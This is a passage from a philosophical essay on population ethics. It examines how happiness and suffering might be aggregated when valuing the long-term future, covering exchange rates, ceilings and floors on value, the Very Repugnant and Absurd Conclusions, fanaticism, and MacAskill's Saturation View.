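The proposal explains why the ten lives of pure suffering seem so much worse than the same amount of pain spread thinly. A patient who endures surgery gets the benefit, while the ten get nothing from the happiness of the thousand. The proposal also relies heavily on the boundaries of a life. Someone could endure thirty years of torture and then enjoy just enough bliss to make the whole life worth living. On this view, creating that person would not make the world worse, even though the later bliss helps them no more during the torture than a stranger's bliss would.

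John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, because it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Defenders of subtraction reply that a good can outweigh a harm without cancelling it. Suppose a vaccine saves thousands of children and leaves one with permanent seizures. The officials who approved it may have been right, but they should still regret what happened to that child, for the child's own sake. A person who loses one banknote and finds two, by contrast, has nothing left to regret. A negative number in a sum can stand for a harm that remains just as real, so subtraction need not be callous. But this reply doesn't determine how large *w* should be, and someone who thinks that ten lives of torment ruin the running example can accept it.

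### Imprecise exchange rates

There may be no exact exchange rate between happiness and suffering. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Elliott Thornley gives the example of a child who must finish five Brussels sprouts to get jelly for dessert. The child knows exactly how both taste, but eating the sprouts to get the jelly may be neither better nor worse than skipping both. Removing one sprout might not change that. If the two options had been exactly equal, removing a sprout would have made eating the rest the better option.

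Thornley therefore evaluates lives with a set of exchange rates. One life is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every rate in the set. In his illustration, happiness gets a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights of happiness and suffering add up to 1, so *w* runs from about 0.67 to 1.5. Suppose a calm life has 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, while a turbulent life has 10 and 6. When happiness has a weight of 0.4, the calm life scores 1 and the turbulent life 0.4. When it has a weight of 0.6, they score 2 and 3.6. Neither life is better than the other, and a little extra happiness in the turbulent life would not change that.

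The zone of indecision grows with the amount of suffering. A life with 6 units of suffering is bad if it has 4 units of happiness or fewer, good if it has 9 or more, and neither good nor bad in between. A life with no suffering and a trace of pleasure is good at every rate. Thornley counts this as an advantage, because a sore finger can then turn a good life into a bad one only when the life contains almost nothing else.

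When the rate *w* is imprecise, only some whole futures can be ranked. The running example is worse than a version that leaves its last ten units idle, whatever the rate, because the idle version has the same goods and no bads. A smaller future might have 500 units of good and no suffering. The running example has 500 more units of good than this future but also 10 more units of bad, so it is better if *w* is below 50 and worse if *w* is above 50. If the acceptable rates run from 10 to 200, neither future is better, even if the smaller one gains one unit of good. Across those rates, the running example's value ranges from 900 to −1,000, so it is also neither better nor worse than extinction.

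Even Thornley's narrow range can have this effect if enough lives are turbulent. Suppose a future with 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering gains 1,000 more people, who each have 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering. The totals are now 9,000 and 7,000. The future scores −600 if happiness has a weight of 0.4, and 2,600 if it has a weight of 0.6. Extinction scores 0 on either weighting, so a future that was better than extinction is now incomparable with it, and no single number can represent its value, even though nobody in the original population lost anything.

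### Farmed animals and the balance of the world

Animal farming is a real example of subtraction applied to the whole world. Forethought weighs the misery of farmed animals against the gains in human wellbeing. This comparison is about the balance of goods and bads at a given time, not the expected value of everything that follows, so a world could have a negative balance today and still have a very good future.

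To estimate the balance, we need the number of animals, how much welfare each can have compared with a human, and how well their lives go. Suppose the average person scores 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and there are four farmed chickens for every person. If a chicken can feel a third as much as a human and its life scores −0.5, the four chickens contribute −0.67, and the balance per person is −0.07. If a chicken can feel only a ninth as much, and the facts about farms stay the same, the four contribute −0.22 and the balance is 0.38.

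Published estimates are just as sensitive. *Weighing Animal Worth* responds to an analysis that subtracted the rising suffering of livestock from the rising welfare of humanity and concluded that net global welfare is probably negative and getting worse. It argues that researchers with different intuitions about animals could have found it positive and increasing. Dividing the animal weights by three would be enough to make the trend roughly flat.

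It is also uncertain how bad the animals' lives are. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* cuts an earlier guess at the intensity of disabling pain to a tenth. In these calculations, the intensity of pain determines how many hours of mild pleasure make up for an hour of agony. The post accepts Julian Jamison's earlier point that fairly small changes to such guesses could turn the estimated value of farmed animals' lives from negative to positive.

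So these estimates don't establish whether the world's balance is positive. Including wild animals would make the answer even less certain, because there are far more of them and nobody knows whether their lives are good on average. Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what chickens feel, which research could reduce. But if Thornley is right, some would remain even if we knew exactly what every animal experiences.

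### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Adding up welfare leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population would be better even if all its members had lives barely worth living. Subtracting suffering from happiness leads to the harsher Very Repugnant Conclusion. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper by MacAskill, gives an example in which a billion galaxies of bliss would be worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus enough lives barely worth living.

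With *w* at 1, the argument needs four steps:

1. Take a world of ten billion people who each have a welfare of 100. Its value is one trillion.
2. Take another world, in which 100 billion people live in agony at −100. Its value is minus ten trillion.
3. Add people to this second world whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.01. Every hundred of them raise its value by 1.
4. After 1.1 quadrillion such additions, the second world is exactly as good as the first. One more person makes it better.

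Giving suffering more weight increases the number of additional people needed but doesn't change the result. With *w* at 100, the second world needs about 100 quadrillion more people instead of 1.1 quadrillion. The argument also holds if the exchange rate is imprecise and represented by a set of rates, as long as the set has a highest rate. If the added lives contain a little pleasure and no pain, they raise the value at every rate in the set, and enough of them make the second world better at all of those rates.

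Some philosophers accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they find the premises harder to reject. The blog post *Utilitarianism wins outright part 8* quotes such an argument by Michael Huemer. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 10. We raise each of them to 11 and add 1,000 people at 0.1. The original ten are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this seems to be an improvement. Next we put all 1,010 people at 0.25. Total welfare rises from 210 to 252.5 and everyone is now equal, which seems to be another improvement. If "better than" is transitive, the last world is better than the first. Huemer concludes that whichever world has the higher total is better, and the Very Repugnant Conclusion follows from that principle. However, neither step adds anyone with a miserable life, so a critic could accept both and still deny that tiny pleasures can make up for agony.

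Another defence is that rival theories do no better. In *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable* (2018), Spears and Budolfson argue that all the leading theories in population ethics, including the view that we should maximise average welfare, imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In *Repugnant conclusions* (2021), they prove that any plausible ranking implies some repugnant conclusion. They infer that such conclusions can't help us choose between theories.

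Averagism, for example, can favour adding many miserable people over a few extremely happy ones. Suppose 1,000 people already exist at −10. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, but adding 9,000 people at −1 raises it to −1.9. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) derives this result for averagism and for some views on which extra lives matter less as the population grows, whenever a large enough background population has negative average welfare. Dean Spears and H. Orri Stefánsson conclude that two leading views of the latter kind come close to simply adding up welfare, given plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well.

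These results make it unreasonable to demand a theory with no repugnant implications, but some of those implications may still be harder to accept than others. Averagism gives the wrong answer in this example because of the people who already exist, whereas simple subtraction ranks the world of agony above the world of bliss even if nobody else has ever lived.

*Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that some instances of the original conclusion are not repugnant at all, which seems right for some of them. Thornley suggests imagining a barely good life as dreamless sleep with a gumdrop's worth of pleasure, rather than as years of boredom. A vast number of such lives is at least not horrible. This argument helps much less with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because billions of people are in agony however we picture the barely good lives.

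The level at which we net suffering against happiness matters here too. A life can be barely worth living because it contains almost nothing, or because it is a "rollercoaster" life, in which great joys only just make up for terrible suffering. If we net within lives, rollercoaster lives can replace the quieter ones in the argument, and then everyone in the second world suffers terribly. MacAskill's proposal in Forethought's *Saturation View* avoids the usual form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving less and less value to experiences that resemble existing ones. It evaluates experiences rather than whole lives, and it still accepts a version of the original Repugnant Conclusion with rollercoaster lives. MacAskill does not find this version repugnant, and is commissioning research on whether most people agree.

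### Putting a ceiling on the balance

Without a limit on how good a future can be, a small chance of a vast one can outweigh almost anything. As Forethought points out, linear views rate a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. To avoid such verdicts, we can subtract first and then put the balance through a curve that flattens out:

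V = x / (1 + x), where x = g − w × b

This is joint aggregation with a ceiling of 1. The formula applies to balances of zero or more, and negative balances need a separate curve. With *w* at 1, the running example has a balance of 990 and scores 990/991, or 0.999. Using all 1,010 units for good would also give 0.999 to three decimal places, so the suffering now makes almost no difference to the score.

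Raising the exchange rate lowers the score only slightly until the balance is nearly gone. The score is 0.999 when *w* is 10 and 0.91 when *w* is 99, but it drops to zero when *w* reaches 100. Scale can hide suffering in the same way. A civilisation with 10,000 units of good and 9,000 of bad has a balance of 1,000 at a rate of 1, so it scores the same as one with 1,000 units of good and no suffering.

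The ceiling also doesn't avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A curve that always rises preserves the order of the balances, so it ranks any two certain futures as plain subtraction does. It changes only comparisons that involve gambles. For example, a certain balance of 10 scores 0.91, while an even chance of 1,000 or nothing scores about 0.5, even though the gamble has the higher expected balance.

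Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a different objection, which they call scale tipping. Suppose that *N* units of good make up for one unit of bad, and that a common-sense utopia around a single star is enough to bring an otherwise empty future close to the ceiling. A future with a million galaxies full of bads and *N* million galaxies full of goods then has a balance of zero, so it is only as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one more star makes it a mostly-great future. If the utopia has a balance of 4, the score jumps from 0 to 0.8.

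Forethought's figures are 10²² stars in 20 billion galaxies, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ stars in a million galaxies. With *N* at 1, the added star is therefore about one in 10¹⁸, and the million galaxies of misery are unchanged. It is very hard to believe that such a small addition could make so large a difference.

Goods and bads will almost never balance so exactly, but even without an exact balance, the civilisation with 10,000 units of good and 9,000 of bad is, on this view, as good as one that has no suffering. Raising the ceiling would make the jump smaller, because one utopia would then be a smaller fraction of the best possible value. But if the ceiling is high enough to make the jump negligible, common-sense utopia is no longer mostly great, and the view gives much the same results as the linear one that the ceiling was supposed to replace. Someone who wants to keep a low ceiling could instead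 apply the curve to the goods alone, before subtracting any bads.

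## Counting goods and bads separately when goodness has a ceiling

Separate aggregation puts the total of goods through one curve and the total of bads through another, then adds the two results:

V = v(g) + v(−b)

For the goods we can keep the curve from joint aggregation, *v(g)* = *g*/(1 + *g*), which rises towards a ceiling of 1. The simplest curve for the bads is its mirror image, *v(−b)* = −*b*/(1 + *b*), which falls towards −1. In the running example, the 1,000 units of good are worth 0.999 and the 10 units of bad are worth −0.909, so the future is worth 0.09. Joint aggregation gave it 0.999, because subtracting 10 units from 1,000 leaves a balance whose value is still close to the ceiling. When the bads are counted separately, their value falls most of the way to −1, and the huge surplus of good can't make up for this because extra good adds almost no value near the ceiling.

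Forethought considers counting goods and bads separately the more natural way to put a ceiling on value, and it avoids scale tipping. A future with a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of bad is worth about zero, and adding one common-sense utopia raises its value by less than one part in 10³⁵. The rule also gives different scores to two futures that joint aggregation treats as equal. A civilisation with 10,000 units of good and 9,000 of bad scores 0.00001, while one with 1,000 units of good and no suffering scores 0.999.

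The discount rule, which multiplies the value of the goods by 1/(1 + *b*), also gives the running example 0.09. Some algebra shows why:

Separate aggregation: V = (g − b) / ((1 + g)(1 + b))

Discount rule: V = g / ((1 + g)(1 + b))

The two formulas differ only by the *b* in the numerator, which hardly matters when there is far more good than bad. But in a future with 1 unit of good and 10 of bad, separate aggregation gives −0.41 and the discount rule gives +0.05. The numerator also shows that separate aggregation with mirror-image curves ranks the same futures above extinction as plain subtraction does at an exchange rate of 1. The two methods give different values for how much better those futures are, and the difference grows with scale. Every row of this table has one unit of bad for each hundred units of good.

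| Goods | Bads | Subtraction | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 0.999999 | 0.0001 |

Growth increases the total value at first. As the value of the goods nears its ceiling, additional goods add little, while additional bads still count against the total. The total therefore falls back towards zero, even though the proportion of goods to bads stays the same.

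### One star among 10²²

Moorhouse and MacAskill take this effect to its limit. They argue that a civilisation spread across the reachable universe would fail to be mostly great if it devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bads. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. A common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the ceiling.
2. Goods and bads are symmetric, so one star's worth of bads is at least half as bad as anything can be.
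3. Humanity can reach about 10²² stars.
4. The ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, so it doesn't matter what the rest of the universe contains.

Suppose that humanity fills all of those stars with goods except one, which it fills with bads. The goods can contribute at most 1, however many stars they fill, and the bads contribute −½ or worse. The total is therefore at most ½, and slightly less than half the value of the best feasible future, because even 10²² stars of good don't quite reach the ceiling. This result holds whatever the exact shape of the curve. If the utopia gets 80 per cent of the way to the ceiling, as in Forethought's table of made-up scores, the one bad star brings the total down to 0.2.

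One part in 10²² is a minute share of anything. The world's wealth is about $400 trillion, and dividing it by 10²² gives 4 × 10⁻⁸ dollars, or four millionths of a cent. (Forethought's own footnote puts the sum at less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which is at least forty times too low. The figure would be right in dollars.)

In absolute terms, however, the bad star is large. It mirrors a common-sense utopia, so it could hold a hundred billion people at any time, all of them wretched. The ceiling makes the first utopia worth as much as all the flourishing that could ever follow it, and anyone who accepts this should expect symmetry to give the first dystopia the same weight.

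### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It uses the curve *x*/(*k* + *x*), where *x* is the number of stars and *k* is the number at which goods reach half their ceiling. If humanity devoted the share of resources in the last column to bads, the future would have about half of the best feasible value.

| Assumption | Share that halves the value |
|---|---|
| As above, with the utopia exactly halfway to the ceiling | 1 in 10²² |
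| The utopia gets 80% of the way | 1 in 4 × 10²² |
| The utopia gets 10% of the way | about 1 in 10²¹ |
| The utopia gets 0.01% of the way | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Each unit of bad counts as 10 units | 1 in 10²³ |
| Humanity can reach only one galaxy | 1 in 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Humanity can reach only 100 stars | about 1 in 100 |

Raising the ceiling increases the share of resources that a mostly great civilisation can devote to bads, but only very slowly. If a civilisation across 10²² stars devotes 1 per cent of its resources to bads, *k* must be about 10²⁰ for it to still be mostly great. A common-sense utopia around one star would then be worth only 10⁻²⁰ of the ceiling, which defeats the purpose of having a ceiling, as it did under joint aggregation.

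MacAskill himself does not hold the symmetry assumption. In draft work on moral uncertainty, he estimates that bads such as suffering should get roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. Weights of this size lower the threshold by the same factor, which hardly matters when the threshold is already one part in 10²². Whether the badness of suffering levels off matters much more. Suppose each star of bads counts −1, however many there are, while the goods keep their ceiling of 1. One bad star among 10²² then makes the future about as good as extinction, and ten make it worth −9.

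The symmetry assumption also includes a claim about efficiency. The people of a common-sense utopia live as they please and don't try to get the most value out of their star. If someone used a star as efficiently as possible to produce suffering, the result could be far worse than the utopia is good, and an even smaller share of the reachable stars would then be enough.

On the stated assumptions, once humanity has many stars, about one star's worth of bads halves the value, however many stars there are. As a civilisation expands, it must therefore keep its bads to a smaller share of its resources to achieve half of the best feasible value. If humanity could only ever reach one star, it could devote about 23 per cent of its resources to bads and still achieve half. Plain subtraction allows a similar share, 25 per cent.

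### A ceiling on the whole universe

The fourth assumption concerns what the ceiling applies to. Forethought thinks the most natural ceiling would apply to the value of the universe as a whole. The observable universe is tiny compared with the rest, which may be infinite, so there are very probably many alien civilisations beyond our reach. Their lives would already have taken the universe far along the curve. Humanity could move it only a little further, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

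Suppose aliens have already produced 1,000,000 units of good, and humanity adds 1,000 more. On the curve *g*/(1 + *g*), the second 500 of these units add 99.9 per cent as much value as the first 500. In an otherwise empty universe, they would add only about 0.1 per cent as much. With the aliens' contribution in place, the value humanity adds grows almost in proportion to its resources, as it does on the linear view, so a common-sense utopia around one star is a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* observes that arguments from the astronomical size of the future are quite strong if value is simply a sum over individuals, and the example suggests that a universe-wide ceiling does little to weaken them.

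This version removes the extreme sensitivity to one bad star, but it makes the value of a human civilisation depend on what aliens have produced. The goods and the bads each have a nearly straight stretch of curve, and the two stretches can have different slopes. If aliens have produced a million units of good and a million of bad, the slopes are equal, and the running example achieves 98 per cent of its potential, as it does under subtraction. If they have produced a million units of good and only 10,000 of bad, each unit of human suffering counts about 10,000 times as much as a unit of human happiness, and the running example is far worse than extinction. The human civilisation is the same in both cases, and its people could never learn which of these universes they live in.

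Parfit made a similar complaint about the view that we should maximise average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Parfit thought that Egyptology could not be relevant to that decision, and the lives of distant aliens seem no more relevant.

A ceiling on the difference humanity makes avoids this dependence, but it can favour a plan that gives the universe worse prospects, which is a serious flaw. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 100 units of good or none. Plan A adds 10 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 110 or 10. Plan B would leave the universe with 11 units if it would otherwise have had 100, and with 111 if it would otherwise have had none. An even chance of 111 or 11 is clearly better than an even chance of 110 or 10, but the ceiling favours Plan A. Plan B makes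 a difference of −89 in one case and +111 in the other, and the curve makes these almost cancel, for an expected score of 0.001. Plan A makes a difference of 10 for certain and scores 0.91.

Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance, the principle that we should not choose a prospect if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. The principle is hard to give up. A defender of the difference-making ceiling can reply that people care about what they themselves achieve. But that gives a person a reason to choose Plan A without making the resulting universe better.

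### Extra people and declining value

Philosophers first studied ceilings of this kind in connection with population size. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that adding people has more value when there are few than when there are many. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, describes one of Hurka's comparisons. We work hard to save the last few members of an endangered species because there are so few of them, and perhaps something similar is true of people.

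Hurka's simpler proposal gives each level of average welfare its own curve, which shows how the value of a world with that average depends on the size of its population. The value of a small population is about equal to its total welfare, while the value of a large one depends mostly on its average. The total value of lives barely worth living can't exceed a ceiling, however many there are, so the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

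It also implies that adding a person with a good life can make the world worse, if that life is below average. Hurka accepted this, but the philosopher James Hudson objected with the example of a hermit who would have a good life and never meet anyone. On Hurka's theory, whether creating the hermit would make the world better can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Theodore Sider found a way to keep the ceiling and avoid this objection, which is to value good and bad lives separately. We rank the good lives from best to worst and the bad lives from worst to least bad, then give each life in a list a little less weight than the one before:

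V = (u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …) + (v₁ + v₂/r + v₃/r² + …)

The *u*s are the welfare levels of the good lives, the *v*s are the negative welfare levels of the bad ones, and *r* is a number slightly above 1. Sider proved that under this formula an extra good life always raises the value and an extra bad life always lowers it, whatever the average. If every good life has a welfare of 1, the combined value of the good lives cannot exceed 1/(1 − 1/*r*), which is 11 when *r* is 1.1.

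Suppose the running example has 1,000 lives at +1 and ten lives at −1. With *r* at 1.1, the ceiling is 11. The good lives are worth almost exactly that and the bad ones −6.8, so the total is 4.2, or 39 per cent of the ceiling. With *r* at 1.01, the ceiling rises to 101 and the total to 91.4, or 91 per cent of it. How much ten miserable lives detract from a thousand good ones therefore depends on how quickly we let the value of extra lives decline, and we can't derive a specific rate from intuitions about endangered species or from the wish to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

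Sider did not endorse the formula. Because it gives the most weight to the best good life, it favours inequality among people who are doing well. When *r* is 1.1, lives at 15 and 5 are together worth 19.5, while two lives at 10 are worth 19.1. The objection about the Egyptians also applies in a different form. If someone creates two hermits, the welfare of the Egyptians can affect how much one hermit's life counts compared with the other's.

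### Parfit's Absurd Conclusion

The totals of Sider's two lists level off in the same way. Parfit had already examined a less symmetrical theory in *Reasons and Persons*, which puts a ceiling on the value of extra happiness but no limit on the badness of extra suffering. He pointed out that declining value does not by itself create a ceiling. If successive lives add 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, but if they add 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, it never reaches 2. The theory he tested applies its ceiling to each period of history separately.

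The theory implies that the existence of a large enough population whose members all live far better than people do today, but with some intense suffering in every life, would be worse than that of ten billion people with lives like ours. This is because the suffering keeps adding up as the population grows, while the value of the happiness cannot rise above its ceiling. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. His distinction between compensated and uncompensated suffering avoids it, because every life in this population is well worth living.

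Parfit next imagined an enormous number of people on Earth-like planets. Nearly all of them live far better than most people today, but one in every ten billion has a disease that causes suffering and makes life not worth living. In one outcome, all of these people live in the same century. In the other, each group of ten billion lives in a different century. The number and quality of lives are the same in both outcomes, yet the theory implies that the first is very bad and the second very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

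For example, suppose that the happiness in any century can be worth at most 100, that ten billion good lives are enough to reach this limit, and that each life of uncompensated suffering counts −1. If 1,000 groups, each with ten billion good lives and one life of uncompensated suffering, live in separate centuries, every century is worth 100 − 1 = 99, and together they are worth 99,000. If all the groups live in one century, their happiness is still worth only 100, but the 1,000 lives of suffering count −1,000, so the total is −900.

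To explain why timing might matter this much, Parfit considered the idea that inequality within a generation is worse than inequality between generations. The idea doesn't help, because in both outcomes one person in every ten billion is much worse off than the others. An easier remedy is to apply a single ceiling to all of history, so that it no longer matters when people live. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that Parfit did not explore this reply. It has some appeal, since modern physics treats space and time as very similar.

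They reject it because it leads to what they call Another Absurd Conclusion. A very good population can become worse, and eventually very bad, when we add more groups of the same size and mixture of lives. With a single ceiling of 100, one planet is worth 99, a hundred planets are worth 0 and a thousand are worth −900, regardless of when their inhabitants live. It could therefore be good that there is life on Earth but bad that there is equally good life on many other planets. Mirror-image curves have a milder form of the same problem. In the earlier table, a future with one part of bad per hundred parts of good never falls below zero, but it loses nearly all its value as it grows from 10 units of good to 1,000,000.

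Someone who believes in the ceiling can reply that this follows from it, because once there is so much happiness that more adds no value, each new planet affects the value of the world only through its victim's suffering. That answer is consistent, and it is more plausible than saying that the date of a life decides whether it makes the world better. But it still requires us to regret the creation of a planet that would have been a splendid world on its own.

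Parfit responded by removing the ceiling on happiness, because he found a limit on the badness of suffering even less plausible. He then needed another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and one of his suggestions was a "valueless level". Extra lives below this level add nothing to the value of an outcome, even if they are worth living, while lives above it add value without limit. This has two awkward results. A future in which billions live just below the level and one person in ten billion suffers is worse than no future. A large enough population just above the level is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Raising the level makes the second result easier to accept but the first harder.

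Beard and Kaczmarek report that Parfit later adopted what he called the Simple View, which holds that any life worth living is good in itself and that such goodness never diminishes. This avoids both absurd conclusions but brings back the problem of fanaticism. Without a ceiling, a tiny chance of a vast enough population can outweigh a guaranteed utopia.

### Whether suffering should have a steeper curve

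Most of these results become more severe if suffering counts for more than happiness. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, distinguishes several ways it might. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick treated the two symmetrically, so that a pain is exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. The view at the other extreme is that pleasure has no value at all. Hurka objects that, on this view, a life with many intense pleasures and a few mild pains would not be worth living. He finds it more plausible that a pain is somewhat worse than an equally intense pleasure is good, which gives pain "some priority over pleasure, but not infinite priority."

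The extra weight can also increase with intensity. Hurka imagines choosing between relieving one person's intense pain and relieving two other people's pains, each just over half as intense. If we simply add up the intensities, we should help the two. If the badness of a pain is instead the square of its intensity, one pain of 10 has a badness of 100, while two pains of 5.5 have a total badness of about 60, so we should help the one.

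These are claims about how bad each pain is. Whether badness levels off as more people suffer is a separate question, and it affects the value of the future more. In the running example, if each unit of bad counts ten times but the curve for bads still mirrors the curve for goods, the value falls from 0.09 to 0.009. If each unit counts once but the curve for bads is a straight line, the value is about −9.

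Hurka had already written about such differences in a 2010 paper, *Asymmetries in Value*. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites that paper and combines the two ideas. On the combined view, each extra happy life adds less value than the last, while each extra miserable life adds just as much disvalue as the last, or at least the disvalue added declines more slowly. The article says only that Hurka "appears sympathetic" to this treatment of suffering. Parfit more clearly supported the suffering half of the view, writing that the badness of extra suffering never declines, but he rejected the ceiling on happiness.

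Other philosophers have also argued that pain is a greater bad than equally intense pleasure is a good. Eric Mathison defends this view in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), a thesis that Hurka supervised. He illustrates the symmetrical alternative with a song worth +10 and a stubbed toe worth −10, which would exactly cancel. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* attributes the difference to the way pain gives us a strong motive to do something while distracting us from doing it. If this is the whole explanation, it supports giving pain extra weight in lives like ours, but perhaps not in the life of a being that could feel pain without losing its concentration.

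Another argument for symmetry draws on the possibility of minds unlike our own. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* sets out the argument that any imbalance between the pains and pleasures of living creatures is an accident of evolution. If so, the argument goes, the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering should be equally intense, and we should expect them to matter equally. This conclusion assumes that equally intense pleasures and pains matter equally. Hurka and Mathison hold that a pain matters more than an equally intense pleasure, so they could accept that the two extremes are equally intense and still deny that they are equally important.

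## Whether badness has a floor

A floor is a limit on how bad a future can be. Parfit thought that extra suffering is never less bad, however much there already is, which rules out a floor. His view is hard to deny, but if we accept it and also compare gambles by their expected value, tiny chances of vast suffering will determine the result of almost every comparison.

Suppose the goods still have a ceiling of 1, while each unit of bad counts −1 without limit. One plan leads to five units of suffering for certain and nothing else, so it is worth −5. Another leads to a future near the ceiling, but with a one-in-a-trillion chance of ten trillion units of suffering. Its expected value is about 1 − 10 = −9, so the first plan is better. Making the disaster a million times less likely would not help if it were also a million times larger. Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* defines fanaticism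 to cover such cases: for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some sufficiently extreme disaster is worse.

Extinction scores 0, so it also beats the second plan. Forethought notes that views with a ceiling on goodness and no floor, or a very deep one, may favour extinction for this reason. These views might not favour it if aliens would settle our part of the universe after we were gone and would be even more likely than we are to make it terrible.

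A floor removes this problem but creates another. Suppose a world contains a million units of suffering and no goods. On the mirror-image curve for bads, −*b*/(1 + *b*), its value is −0.999999. No amount of further suffering can lower that value by more than about a millionth, while two millionths of a unit of good would raise it by more. If a unit of good is a flourishing life of 80 years, two millionths of it is less than an hour and a half, so the curve implies that adding any amount of torment would be worthwhile if it also added an hour and a half of flourishing life.

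Moorhouse and MacAskill reject floors under separate aggregation because of cases like this, and they object to floors under joint aggregation for a different reason. Suppose a world's balance is −1,000, which the same curve turns into −0.999. A gamble has an even chance of adding either 1,000 units of good, which would bring the balance to zero, or 10³⁰ units of suffering, which would lower the value only to about −1. The gamble is therefore worth about −0.5, which is better than −0.999, so on this curve it is worth taking.

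With separate curves, a floor can also let a future with far more bad than good score about as well as extinction, or better. A future with a million units of good and a billion units of bad scores about −0.000001, just below extinction. If the floor were only half as deep as the ceiling is high, the same future would score about +0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such shallow floors entirely implausible. They conclude that any meaningful floor seems implausible, since a terrible world could apparently always become twice as bad by growing or by containing worse suffering.

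### Small steps towards a tiny chance

The dilemma does not depend on a particular curve. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, derive it from a series of small trades. Their example uses years of happy life, but they note that the argument also works with suffering. In that version, the series starts with one year of suffering for certain. The first trade replaces it with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, the second with a 99.8 per cent chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade makes the suffering ten times as long and multiplies its probability by 0.999, which seems to make things worse. After 50,000 trades, the prospect is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of suffering with a probability below one in 10²¹. If every trade makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, this prospect is worse than the certain year.

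In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, someone who accepts the conclusion is negatively reckless, and someone who denies that every step makes things worse is negatively timid. The only other option is to give up transitivity. If we rank prospects by expected value, timidity requires a floor, and the curve shows where the steps stop making things worse. If a year of suffering counts as one unit, the first three steps still make things worse, but the fourth, from 1,000 years to 10,000, is a slight improvement, because the small drop in probability matters more than 9,000 extra years of suffering.

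If badness has a floor, it can also be worth risking far worse outcomes for tiny gains. Suppose a fair coin decides between 10¹⁰ years of misery and one hour of happiness, a mirror image of one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples. We could change the outcomes to 10⁸⁰ years of misery or one hour and one second of happiness. If 10¹⁰ years of misery is already close enough to the floor, the extra second is worth the change. Beckstead and Thomas find such risk-seeking especially implausible, and they think their arguments count more heavily against a floor than against a ceiling.

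A floor also doesn't stop remote possibilities from dominating decisions. Suppose historians report that the past contained a million units of suffering, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are wrong and it contained none. The present contains 20 units. One policy would relieve all 20 if the historians are right, and another would relieve one unit if they are wrong. With a floor on the badness of the whole of history, the second policy is worth more than a hundred times as much as the first, yet nearly everyone would choose the first.

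The alternative has problems too. Imagine a gamble with a half chance of 2 units of suffering, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. Without a floor, its expected badness is infinite, so the gamble is worse than every possible result. A person facing it would be relieved to learn the result, whatever it was, even if it was more than a trillion units. Beckstead and Thomas also show that reckless views lead to an obsession with infinite outcomes. Someone who held such a view and was almost certain that infinite suffering was impossible would still give up any finite good to make it slightly less likely.

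*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that these implications are worth accepting because the alternatives are worse. Avoiding fanaticism means turning down attractive trades and letting events in ancient Egypt affect how we rank our options today. The paper mainly discusses enormous amounts of value, but letting remote events affect our rankings is at least as troubling when the options involve suffering.

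If we are unsure which view is right and combine them by weight, even a small weight on a view without a floor leaves the combined badness without a limit. Suppose we give a weight of 0.999 to a view with a floor and 0.001 to a view without one. A billion units of suffering then contributes about −1 through the first view and −1,000,000 through the second. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if we treat moral uncertainty by expected utility theory and respect the agreement of all the views we take seriously, giving any credence to a reckless view makes our preferences reckless. They note that we could avoid this by acting only on the view we find most likely, but we would then ignore even a large chance that another view is right.

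### Capping each type of experience

MacAskill's Saturation View, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney and published as a draft in April 2026, replaces one overall limit with a great many small ones. It starts from the judgment that a world of varied, excellent lives is better than a world that contains only copies of the best of them. Forethought's draft turns this into a value function in four steps:

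1. Each experience belongs to a type, defined by what the experience is like. How good or bad it is does not affect its type.
2. The goodness of all the good experiences of a type is added up, and so, separately, is the badness of all the bad ones.
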